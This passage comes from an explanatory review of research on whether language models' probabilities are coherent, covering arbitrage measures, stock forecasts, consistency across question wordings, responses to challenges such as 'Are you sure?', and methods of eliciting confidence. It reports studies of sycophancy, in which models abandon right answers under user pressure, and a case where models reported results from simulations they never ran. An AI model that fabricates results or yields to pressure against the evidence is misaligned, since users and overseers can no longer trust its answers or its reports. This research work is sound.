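Here bᵢ is the stake on event i, positive if the bettor buys and negative if the bettor sells. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't, so bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) is the bettor's profit on one bet in one outcome. The sum is the total profit from all the bets in that outcome. The minimum is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome, and the maximum is the highest worst-case profit that any allowed stakes can achieve. Without the limit on total stakes, a bettor could raise the profit indefinitely by betting more.

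For the probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, the best stakes are −½ on each event. If the claim is true, the bettor loses ½ × 0.3 = 0.15 on the first bet and gains ½ × 0.6 = 0.30 on the second. If it is false, the bettor gains 0.35 on the first and loses 0.20 on the second. The profit is 0.15 either way, which is the earlier profit of 30 cents divided by the two units staked.

A computer can find the best stakes with a linear program, a standard method for problems where the goal and all the conditions are weighted sums. The program finds the largest number t such that some set of stakes earns at least t in every outcome. Each outcome adds one condition, and the cap on total stakes adds another.

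The arbitrage profit also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. The nearest coherent pair to 0.7 and 0.6 is 0.55 and 0.45, which moves each number by 0.15. In general, the profit equals the smallest d such that moving each stated probability by at most d can make the set coherent. The profit cannot be larger than d, because a bettor makes nothing on average at coherent prices, and moving each price by at most d can add at most d per unit staked. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short proof that it cannot be smaller, and notes that the result was known before anyone applied it to language models.

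The same gap produces a smaller profit when exploiting it takes more bets. In one case from Andrews and Sarkar, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock's return falling in one range, 0.3833 to the next range, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The separate probabilities add up to 0.7833, leaving a gap of 0.0334. The bettor has to spread the stake over three bets, so the guaranteed profit is about 0.011. With a gap of the same size between a claim and its denial, the bettor would need only two bets and would make 0.017.

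The method gets harder to apply as events are added, because each new event can double the number of possible outcomes. Dragonevskiy points out that checking full coherence is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. In practice, testers check a limited set of events. Adding events can raise the measured profit but never lower it, so a score of zero applies only to the questions the tester asked.

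### Forecasts of stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar gave models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked about the next one. They divided returns into four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise, where "large" meant more than one standard deviation of that stock's daily returns. Any one, two or three of these ranges made an event, so each stock had 14 events. They asked each question in a separate session, and the model had to reply with a probability to four decimal places.

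The sample covered 100 stock-days, two stocks on each of 50 dates in late 2025. Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 probabilities from 15 models. Most came from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that had seemed particularly coherent in early trials. Its average arbitrage profit was 0.0021, and on six of the 100 stock-days the profit was at least 0.01. These faults are small, but rounding cannot explain them, because it could produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

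The other models did worse, with average profits as high as 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Its answers typically differed from the nearest coherent set of probabilities by about 20 percentage points on at least one event. The models' Brier scores, the mean squared difference between probability and outcome, varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. This may be because daily stock returns are hard to predict. Arbitrage profit clearly separated 101 of the 105 possible pairs of models, while the Brier score separated only 32. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

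Incoherence increased when the questions were more closely linked. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks together, such as whether both would rise slightly, the average profit rose by 0.0024 compared with separate questions about each stock. Some of that increase could come from having more events, so they compared sets of eight events that differed only in how tightly they were linked. A tightly linked set included all the parts of one event, such as a small rise in one stock combined with each possible range for the other, so the probabilities of the parts had to add up to that of the whole. The profit was still higher for these sets, by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days.

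Changes to the wording or grouping of the questions also mattered, even though the events stayed the same. These experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B:

| Change to the request | Effect on arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| Add a count of past returns in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count them itself, then apply judgment | Much higher |
| Name the company | Somewhat higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline about it | Much higher |
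| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
| Ask about two loosely related events together | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Average up to five answers to each question | Slightly lower |
| Add an irrelevant personal note | Usually higher, up to about ten times |

The model's forecasts fit together better when it was given the counts, but worse when it was told to do the counting itself, possibly because it had to count and adjust again in each session and could do so differently for each event. The headline may have made the fit worse for a similar reason. Relevant news should change a forecast, but the forecasts no longer fit together if the model interprets the news differently each time.

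Averaging made little difference because 95% of the answers were the same in all five runs. Sampling noise therefore explains little of this model's incoherence.

The irrelevant notes included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases came from a note in which the user felt optimistic and one in which the user admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%". The same note accompanied every question, so a note that pulled the probabilities of both an event and its opposite towards 70% would move their sum towards 140%. An optimistic user might have real information about a stock, but the probabilities for all 14 events should still fit together.

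The test doesn't require known outcomes, so Andrews and Sarkar could also ask about a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead, even though nobody can score the accuracy of the ten-year forecasts until the mid-2030s. The average profits were between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the average for next-day forecasts.

### Separate conversations and shared ones

Asking about all 14 events together removed almost all the incoherence, and a smaller experiment on current affairs had a similar result. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for probabilities of events such as a film getting a particular critics' score. They tested whether the answers followed three rules: the probabilities of all the alternatives must add up to 1, a narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, and two descriptions of the same event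 must get the same probability. When they asked each question in a separate chat, a Dutch book was possible in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the related questions in one chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for the open model Gemma 4 31B.

Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the rules of probability but keep no shared record across conversations. That fits the results, but a model asked both questions in the same chat can give an event a probability of 0.7 and then subtract to get 0.3 for its opposite. The two answers are then coherent even if 0.7 was a poor estimate. Most users ask one question at a time, so separate sessions are a better guide to the answers different users will get.

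The way models learn may cause some of the incoherence between sessions. Dragonevskiy imagines a training text by two authors with recognisable styles, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. A model that predicts this text perfectly should give the claim a high probability when a question resembles the first author's style and a low one when it resembles the second's. If those probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, a bettor can sell the model a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true for 70 cents in the first style, buy it back for 30 cents in the second, and keep 40 cents whether or not the claim is true. Both probabilities are correct as predictions of the text, but a user's style is no evidence about the claim, so it shouldn't change the model's answer.

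### Ten questions about the same item

Andrews and Sarkar compressed the incoherence of a whole set of answers into one number. Li and colleagues measured each rule separately, which makes it easier to see what goes wrong. They compared Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities, with Qwen3.8-27B on 100 pairs of sentences and 60 medical research questions. Exactly one of three labels applies to each item. For a pair of sentences, the labels are "entailment", "contradiction" and, if neither applies, "neutral".

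Each item comes with ten questions, of four forms. For one pair of sentences about screening patients for substance abuse, 3% of the human annotators chose entailment, 37% neutral and 60% contradiction. A coherent model whose probabilities happened to match those shares would answer like this:

| Question | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label X? | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
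| Is the label not X? | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Is the label one of the other two? | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Which label applies? (one question) | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

These answers must satisfy several rules, whatever the right label is. The next table shows the average size of the violations for Jev and Qwen. Qwen's probabilities here come from the first token of its reply.

| Rule | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, first token |
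|---|---|---|
| "X" and "not X" add up to 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| "X" and "one of the other two" add up to 1 | 0.054 | 0.343 |
| The three separate labels add up to 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
| "Y or Z" equals "Y" plus "Z" | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| "Not X" equals "one of the other two" | 0.060 | 0.106 |
| "X" has the same probability in both the yes-or-no and the choice question | 0.091 | 0.131 |
| "Y" is no more likely than "not X" or "Y or Z" | 0.013 | 0.033 |

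Li and colleagues collected Qwen's stated probabilities only for "X" and "not X", and these missed the first rule by 0.122. The guaranteed profit on each pair of bets is half the negation gap. It comes to 0.032 for Jev, 0.061 for Qwen's stated probabilities and 0.147 for Qwen's other probabilities. These figures fall within the range that Andrews and Sarkar found for stock forecasts, but the tasks are too different to rank the models across both studies.

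#### Separating incoherence from noise

Jev's answers vary slightly when a tester repeats a question, so some of its gaps could be random. To estimate how much, Li and colleagues asked every question twice and compared the two sums for each pair. If s and n are the probabilities of "X" and "not X", the repeat-noise floor is the average of

|(s₁ − s₂) + (n₁ − n₂)| / √2

where the subscripts mark the first and second run. Any stable incoherence appears in both runs and cancels out, leaving only the noise. Suppose the sums are 1.09 and 1.07. Both are well above 1, but they differ by only 0.02, so this pair contributes 0.014 to the floor. The division by √2 is needed because the difference between two noisy sums varies more than a single sum does.

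Jev's floor was 0.013, so its average gap of 0.064 was about five times what noise alone would produce. Averaging its two answers to each question before checking the rule only reduced the gap to 0.063. Li and colleagues measured Qwen's floor on 20 items and found it was 0.006, compared with a gap of 0.293.

#### Ruling out misleading comparisons

Jev could also look more coherent than Qwen just because it is more confident, since answers near 0 or 1 leave less room for a gap. Li and colleagues therefore compared only the 253 pairs where the two models had given "X" similar probabilities. Jev's gap fell to 0.028 and Qwen's to 0.257, so the difference between them stayed at 0.229.

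Double negatives, another possible cause, do not seem to explain the gap. "Contradiction" already means that something is false, so a model might misread "not contradiction", but Qwen's gap rose to 0.385 without labels of this kind. Its worst results were on "entailment", which got an average probability of 0.11, while "not entailment" got only 0.42.

The source of the probabilities made a larger difference. On average, Qwen's first-token probabilities for "X" and "not X" added up to 0.26 less than 1, while its stated probabilities added up to 0.05 more than 1. The incoherence therefore depends partly on how the tester gets probabilities from the model. Qwen's stated probabilities were off by more than 0.1 in 12% of pairs, compared with 19% for Jev's, but when they were off, the error was often very large. Someone who wants to avoid occasional large errors might prefer Jev, even though its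 smaller errors are more common.

A user who relied only on confident answers would avoid most of Jev's incoherence but hardly any of Qwen's. Jev's average gap was 0.142 on the pairs where its answer about "X" was least confident and 0.018 where it was most confident. For Qwen's first-token probabilities, the corresponding gaps were 0.296 and 0.272.

#### What a single question form would miss

When Li and colleagues asked Jev about the three labels separately, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Exactly one label is right for each item, so "the label is X" is true in a third of these questions, but Jev's average probability for it was 0.380. A tester can find this calibration error without knowing any item's correct label. The excess of about 0.047 per label also explains most of the gap between "X" and "not X", because the "not X" answers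 were almost right on average.

With labelled data, a calibration check of these yes-or-no questions would find the same excess. A check of the question "Which label applies?" would miss it, because Jev's probabilities for the three options always add up to 1 when the question is asked that way. Calibration checks can also miss faults that differ from item to item. If a model's sums are too high on half the items and too low on the rest, the errors may cancel in the averages even though the probabilities are incoherent on almost every item. Users therefore shouldn't treat Jev's separate yes-or-no probabilities as shares of a whole, or choose a cut-off using one form of question and apply it to another.

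The study used only one wording for each form of question and did not test ordinary paraphrases. "Not X" and "one of the other two" mean the same thing here, yet Jev's answers to them differed by 0.060 on average, nearly as much as its negation gap. Some apparent failures of logic may therefore be sensitivity to wording. Results also vary with the task and the model. Li and colleagues cite an audit in which Jev's negation gap was only 0.016 when it sorted texts by topic, and a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its denial summed to almost exactly 1. A model could also satisfy every rule without its probabilities carrying any information about the item, for example by always giving 1/3 to "X" and 2/3 to "not X".

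Dragonevskiy saw a similar problem when training small models to leave no guaranteed profit. The training cut negation errors by a factor of about 100, but in half the runs the model's answers became uninformative. Adding a calibration target, which requires some known answers, prevented this without reducing accuracy. In a larger, seven-billion-parameter model, near-zero incoherence mostly coincided with near-total confidence. A low arbitrage profit can therefore come from useless or overconfident answers as well as from good ones.

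### Do models make the same errors as people?

People's probabilities are incoherent too, often in predictable ways. Support theory, published by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler in 1994, predicts that people's probabilities for a claim and its denial add up to about 1, while those for three or more alternatives add up to more than 1. It also predicts that a possibility seems more likely when its parts are listed. For example, people would give a higher probability to "a fault in the battery, the fuel system or another part of the engine" than to "an engine fault".

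Jev partly fits this description. Its sums were closer to 1 for two alternatives than for three, but Li and colleagues attribute most of both errors to each label's probability being too high by the same small amount, which is added three times when there are three labels. Qwen's first-token probabilities showed the opposite of the human pattern, because its three labels added up to only 0.71. Neither model gave more probability to a possibility when the question listed its parts. Both gave "Y or Z" less than "not X", by 0.050 for Jev and 0.063 for Qwen. These results suggest that human biases are a poor guide to where these models will fail.

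### Do probabilities change correctly with new evidence?

All these tests compare probabilities based on the same information. When new evidence arrives, Bayes' rule determines how the probabilities should change. If two explanations are equally likely and a test result is three times as likely under the first, the probability of the first should rise from 0.5 to 0.75. According to *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013), the philosopher David Lewis extended the betting argument to support the claim that people should plan to update this way.

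Filbry and colleagues tested whether models' probabilities fit together. In a game of Twenty Questions about animals, they collected a model's own estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal. They combined these estimates by Bayes' rule and compared the result with the model's overall probabilities. This is a contradiction probe because it compares the model's estimates with each other, so a model whose estimates about animals were wrong could still pass. In a second test, the model had to identify which of eight invented kinds of protein it had. It was given the probability of every measurement for each kind, so the researchers could calculate the right answer exactly.

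Without extra reasoning, all five models tested did badly at both tasks. By the end, the probability they gave the true answer was typically at least 30 percentage points lower than that given by an ideal reasoner choosing its own questions or measurements. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal reasoner on the protein task, and in the animal game its updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

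A harder protein task had no exact formula, so it required a computer simulation. Models identified this requirement, but when they could not run code, they sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run. When Filbry and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal reasoner.

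## Whether an answer survives being challenged

A challenge probe tests how a model responds to an objection, which is evidence when it comes from a well-informed user. The model answers a question, the tester replies with something like "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong", and the model keeps or changes its answer. If the question has only one right answer, a changed answer contradicts the first, but that alone doesn't show whether the model gave in or corrected itself.

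### Four possible outcomes

With correctness labels, a tester can sort the results into four groups:

| First answer | Right after the challenge | Wrong after the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right kept | Right abandoned |
| Wrong | Wrong corrected | Wrong kept |

"Wrong kept" here includes swapping one wrong answer for another.

A flip rate, the share of answers a model changes when challenged, counts both corrected errors and abandoned right answers. Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 questions right and then change 20 answers when challenged, giving both a flip rate of 20%. If the first corrects 20 errors and the second abandons 20 right answers, they end with 90 and 50 right answers respectively.

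Some studies of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, still use such a measure. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) counts any changed answer after a challenge as sycophancy, though it also reports accuracy. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, separates changes towards the right answer from changes away from it, but its overall sycophancy rate includes both, as *FIGS* (2026) points out.

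Whether challenging a model improves its accuracy depends on how often it was right to begin with. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, writes a for the share of first answers that are right, k for the share of right answers the model abandons and c for the share of wrong answers it corrects. The change in accuracy is then

(1 − a)c − ak

which is positive only when a is below c/(c + k). On one set of science questions, the small open model OLMo 2 7B corrected 36.8% of its wrong answers and abandoned 12.8% of its right ones, so the break-even point was 74.2%. It had started at 76.6%, and its accuracy fell by 1.2 points. A drop that small could be chance, but the formula shows how a model can correct errors far more readily than it abandons right answers and still lose accuracy.

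### How far an answer should move

Suppose a model's answers each have an 80% chance of being right, and users object to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Out of 100 answers, 80 are right and draw 16 objections, while 20 are wrong and draw 12. After an objection, the probability that the answer is right is 16/28, or about 57%. The model should become much less confident but keep its answer, which is still more likely to be right than wrong. If the question has only two options, an objection from these users should change the answer only if the model's confidence was below 75% before the objection. With more options, an answer's probability can fall below 50% and the answer can still be the best one.

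How much an objection should lower the model's confidence depends on how much more often users object to wrong answers than to right ones. If they objected to both equally often, the probability would stay at 0.8. A tester who challenges every answer objects to right and wrong answers equally often, so the challenge is no evidence of an error. But the model may be unable to distinguish a scripted challenge from a real user's doubt, in which case some loss of confidence is reasonable even in a test.

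A challenge that carries no evidence can still help if it prompts the model to recheck its work. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B answered about 7,200 trivia questions, judged its own answers and then answered again. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% without any outside information. The model always gave its most probable answer, so chance differences between samples cannot explain the gain. But when judging its answers, the model approved 68% of the wrong ones, along with 98% of the right ones.

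Rechecking an answer also takes tokens. Lee challenged Qwen3-4B with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied the limit on the length of its reply. With at most 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. A test that allowed only short replies would have missed most of the corrections.

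Nobody knows exactly how often users object to right and wrong answers. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) therefore treat Bayes' rule as a standard for judging whether a change of answer was warranted, not as a description of how models work. They also judge a change by the evidence available at the time, because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer.

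Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, use the model's own estimates in place of the missing figures, much as Filbry and colleagues did in the game of Twenty Questions. They ask the model how likely an outcome is, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome did or didn't occur. They then compare the probability these estimates imply with the one the model gives after seeing the evidence. The method works even for moral judgments and other questions without an agreed answer.

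To separate deference to the user from a response to evidence, Atwell and colleagues present the same opinion as either the user's or a third party's. If a model shifts more when the opinion is the user's, that suggests deference, though a user might also know more than an unnamed stranger. They found this larger shift in several models. It mostly increased error in models that already overreacted to evidence, but could reduce error in models that underreacted.

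### The Certainty Robustness Benchmark

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, challenged four models from 2025 on 200 maths and reasoning questions from LiveBench, a benchmark designed to avoid questions that models have seen in training. After each first answer, they tried three separate follow-ups: "Are you sure?", "You are wrong!" and a request for a confidence score from 1 to 100. They marked the answers by hand without knowing which model had written them.

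| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right abandoned | Wrong corrected | Right afterwards | "You are wrong!": right abandoned | Wrong corrected | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 174 | 14 | 11 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 67 | 30 | 11 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 132 | 93 | 11 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 79 | 14 | 18 | 77 |

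Which model abandons more of its right answers depends on how the challenge is worded. Claude abandoned 71% of its right answers when told it was wrong, but only 7% when asked whether it was sure. GPT-5.2 abandoned 23% when told it was wrong and 54% when asked whether it was sure. Saadat and Nemzer suggest that the models learned different conversational habits in training, but the benchmark does not test that explanation.

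Llama's accuracy rose after both challenges, partly because it had more wrong answers to correct (127) than right answers to lose (73). After "Are you sure?" it corrected 9% of its errors, compared with 23% for Gemini.

The benchmark also gives each model a robustness score, which is less informative than these counts. A question earns two points if the model answers correctly both times, one if it does so once and none otherwise. Dividing the total by four gives a score from 0 to 100, which is the average of the model's accuracy before and after the challenge. Abandoning a right answer therefore earns as much as correcting a wrong one. This is why GPT-5.2 scores 50 after "Are you sure?" and Llama only 38, although Llama abandoned far fewer of its right answers.

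The confidence score has a similar weakness. It adds the stated confidence when an answer is right and subtracts it when the answer is wrong. Gemini had the highest total, 13,795, but it would have scored 13,800 by stating a confidence of 100 every time, so its score is no evidence of good calibration. Claude scored 7,876 and GPT-5.2 scored 8,543, well above the 6,200 and 6,600 they would have scored with constant certainty, so they must have been less confident on average in their wrong answers than in their right ones. Yet these two models abandoned the largest numbers of right answers, which shows that a model can give up right answers when challenged even if its confidence is somewhat informative about correctness.

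### Earlier work on sycophancy

Researchers had documented the problem well before these models existed. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used tests written by language models to measure how often a model adopts the user's view. They found that this was more common in larger models and after training on human feedback, as Tran (2026) summarises in *Not One Belief*. The next year, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants and traced it partly to human raters, who sometimes preferred an agreeable answer to a correct one.

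The FlipFlop experiment (Laban and colleagues, 2023) tested how models respond when their answers are challenged. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" in that experiment changed 46% of answers on average across ten models and seven tasks. This flip rate includes corrections, but accuracy often fell because the models abandoned more right answers than they corrected wrong ones.

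### Attachment to old answers and overreaction to criticism

Models can keep an answer too readily in one setting and give it up too easily in another. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports both faults in Gemma 3 12B. The researchers asked Gemma to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then gave it advice from a fictional second model and told it how accurate that model was. In some conditions the prompt showed Gemma's first answer, and in others the researchers hid it.

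Across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its original answer 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. Showing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although this added no evidence that the answer was correct. Simple copying doesn't explain this, because when the researchers presented a wrong answer as Gemma's own in an easier task, Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers.

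Opposing advice, on the other hand, had too much influence. When there are two options, Bayes' rule favours switching only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's own confidence. An adviser who is right 50% of the time is no better than a coin toss and should change nothing. Yet when Gemma couldn't see its first answer, it usually switched on this adviser's word if its confidence had been below 0.77. The other switching points were also too high:

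| Adviser's stated accuracy | Bayes' rule favours switching below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it by about the right amount. GPT-4o also overreacted to opposing advice.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a related bias in six open models, whose confidence was up to 26% higher for their own answers than for identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's made the model less overconfident.

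It also matters whether the user proposes another answer. Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions, of which it got 119 right, and then tried different follow-ups:

| Follow-up | Right abandoned, of 119 | Wrong corrected, of 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask it to answer again | 5 | 0 |
| Say the answer is wrong | 71 | 12 |
| Suggest a wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| Say the answer is wrong and give the right one | 15 | 65 |

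Most of the 15 losses in the last row are marking errors, where the first answer was already right in another form. The 65 corrections show that the model usually accepts a right answer when a user supplies it. Wrong answers swayed it less often. When Tran put one into the same challenge, the model abandoned 30 of its 119 right answers. Its answers will still improve with a knowledgeable user and get worse with a mistaken one. The short replies that Tran requested may partly explain its poor record when nobody suggested an answer, and a trivia answer also offers less to recheck than a calculation.

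### When resistance is stubbornness

A developer could make a model pass every challenge probe by training it never to change an answer, but the model would then keep its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Shapira and colleagues found signs of this trade-off in recent models. They suggested an answer that conflicted with the model's own and attributed it either to the user or to a source they described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. The suggestion was right in half the cases.

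Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, Opus adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 98%. Opus looks much less sycophantic on the first measure, but it barely distinguished between a user's opinion and a textbook, and much of its resistance would have blocked useful corrections. However, the model's only evidence that the source was reliable was a statement in the prompt.

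Instructions to resist the user had a similar side effect, making models less willing to accept the trustworthy sources too. The two effects were closely correlated. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy mostly consists of giving a user's claim too much weight as evidence. They found that models followed a user's false claim about as often when told that the user would never see the reply, which is hard to explain if sycophancy is an attempt to please the user.

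Training can also make a model less likely to correct its wrong answers, though it doesn't always. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained open models to keep right answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B became 32.9 percentage points less likely to abandon a right answer, but also 53.7 points less likely to correct a wrong one when given a passage with the evidence. On questions about less well-known people and things, it became 41.9 points less likely to abandon a right answer and 9.6 points more likely to correct a wrong one. For three of the four models, training for both goals at once reduced the number of datasets with a trade-off.

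### What a fair test needs

A fair test has to give the model both good reasons and pressure to change its answer. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) combines the two in one question. The user insists on one wrong answer while a supplied passage supports another. A model counts as sycophantic if it follows the user and stubborn if it keeps its original answer. Because the passages are deliberately untrue, a model counted as stubborn may have kept a correct answer.

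Testers should also try several wordings. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) uses eleven, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "Correct yourself immediately", and reports that models agree with the user more when the wording is more aggressive. Two wordings being compared should differ in only one respect. SycEval reported that models give in more often if the user objects before the model answers. Gupta and colleagues noticed that SycEval's mildest early objections named an alternative answer, while the matching late ones did not. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that agreed with the user by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. When both the early and late objections named an answer, models gave in more often to the late ones in three of five tests.

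The position of the instruction about how to format the reply can affect how often a model abandons right answers. Gupta and colleagues moved this instruction from the challenge to the original question and retested two small models on the same 36 questions. One model abandoned right answers 19.0 percentage points more often, and the other did so 7.8 points less often.

The tester should run each challenge several times, because a model that gives in 20% of the time may never appear to if the tester records only its most probable reply. As a control, the tester should also repeat the question without objecting, since some answers change anyway. The tester should mark the final answer and ignore any apology. In one of Lee's tests, OLMo 2 opened about 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", but it abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers.

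Asking for the model's confidence before and after the challenge also helps. In the earlier example, the best response to an objection was to keep the answer and lower the confidence from 0.8 to 0.57. A test that records only the answers cannot distinguish that response from one that ignores the user.

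## What a model's confidence measures

Comparing a model's confidence scores before and after a challenge is useful only if the tester knows what the scores measure. A score could reflect how likely the answer is to be right, how likely the model is to produce those exact words, or how likely it is to keep its answer when challenged. This depends partly on how the tester obtains the score.

### How testers get a confidence score

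The table shows five ways to score the answer "Canberra" to the question "What is the capital of Australia?", with invented outputs.

| Method | What the tester asks | What comes back | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, number | The question, then "Give your best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that it is right" | "Canberra, 0.9" | 0.90 |
| Stated confidence, phrase | "You answered 'Canberra'. Choose the phrase that fits your confidence", with ten phrases and their ranges | "Highly likely", listed as 0.8 to 0.9 | Midpoint, 0.85 |
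| Token confidence | The question, then "Give only the answer" | "Can" with probability 0.64, then "berra" with 1.00 | √(0.64 × 1.00) = 0.80 |
| P(True) | The question, then "Proposed answer: Canberra. Is it true or false?" | "True" with probability 0.60, "False" with 0.15 | 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80 |
| Agreement confidence | The question ten times, at a temperature above zero | "Canberra" five times, "The city of Canberra" twice, "Sydney" three times | 7/10 = 0.70 |

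Any model that follows instructions can state its confidence when asked. Many commercial models don't reveal token probabilities, so stated confidence is often the only score a tester can get without repeating the question many times.

When an answer has several tokens, token confidence combines their probabilities. Multiplying them gives the probability that the model writes the whole answer, but longer answers tend to score lower, so five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59. The geometric mean used in the table corrects for length, and the same five tokens give 0.9. But tokens that are easy to predict can inflate it. The model in the table has a 0.64 chance of writing "Canberra", and the near-certain second half of the word raises the score to 0.80.

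On a multiple-choice question, the tester can read the probability the model assigns to each option's number or letter. These probabilities are often too extreme. Temperature scaling makes them less extreme by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. The tester picks the T that gives the best calibration on a separate set of questions. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, used T = 4.1 for GPT-4o on one set of trivia questions. With that value, probabilities of 0.97 for one option and 0.01 for each of three others become about 0.50 and 0.17.

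Models that reason before answering are harder to score this way. The reasoning usually determines the answer before the model writes it, so the answer's token probability is close to 1 even if the reasoning was poor. On some tests, Kumaran therefore cut the reasoning off at 95% of its length and measured the probability of each answer option at that point.

P(True) also uses token probabilities, but it takes them from the model's verdict on an answer, not from the answer itself. A long or oddly worded answer therefore doesn't get a lower score just because its words are hard to predict. The answer can come from the same model, another model or a person.

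To calculate agreement confidence, the tester has to decide which answers count as the same. Counting only identical strings would give "Canberra" 0.5 in the table, while grouping answers by meaning gives 0.7. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) put two answers in one group if each entails the other, and other researchers ask a model to judge whether answers match. Semantic entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, takes account of the share pᵢ of every group and not just the largest. If seven of ten answers are Canberra, agreement confidence is 0.7, but semantic entropy is 0.61 if the other three are all Sydney and 0.94 if they are three different cities.

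### Turning "probably" into a number

The phrase scale in the table avoids most of the difficulty with words because it prints a range beside each phrase, so "highly likely" is defined as 0.8 to 0.9. The scale loses some precision at the ends. Its midpoints run from 0.05 to 0.95, so a model that used the top phrase only for answers that were always right would still look five points underconfident.

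In ordinary text, phrases about likelihood have no defined probability ranges. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked the others what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

When a model expresses confidence in words, its measured calibration depends on the probability the tester assigns to those words. Suppose a model attaches "probably" to 100 answers and 70 are right. A tester who converts the word to 0.7 will find the model perfectly calibrated, while one who converts it to 0.8 will find it ten points overconfident. A survey can supply the average probability people assign to the word, but individual users will still read it differently.

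A hedge may also be part of the claim rather than a sign of how confident the model is in it. "The letter was probably a forgery" can accurately report what historians think, and a model could be almost certain of that report. A program that searches for hedging words would count the sentence as a low-confidence answer.

### The same answer with different token scores

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), and Lin, Hilton and Evans taught a model to express its uncertainty in words. Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that asking a model for a probability gave better calibration than estimating one from repeated samples. Xiong and colleagues then found that agreement among answers did better than stated confidence, and Ni and colleagues found that token confidence did better on less common questions.

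Kim and Kang (2026) show in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that comparisons like these can depend on how the tester measures token confidence. They tested five open models of seven to nine billion parameters on four question sets, for a total of 20 settings. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when computing its token score. One version used the bare question followed by "Answer:". Another used the original prompt, which had asked for a short guess and its probability.

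The comparison of stated and token confidence used expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. With only the question as the prompt, the two methods' errors differed by 0.304 on average. Switching to the original prompt changed this difference by 0.287, nearly as much as the difference itself. The switch also changed which method had the lower error in 8 of the 20 settings, counting only changes too large to explain by chance.

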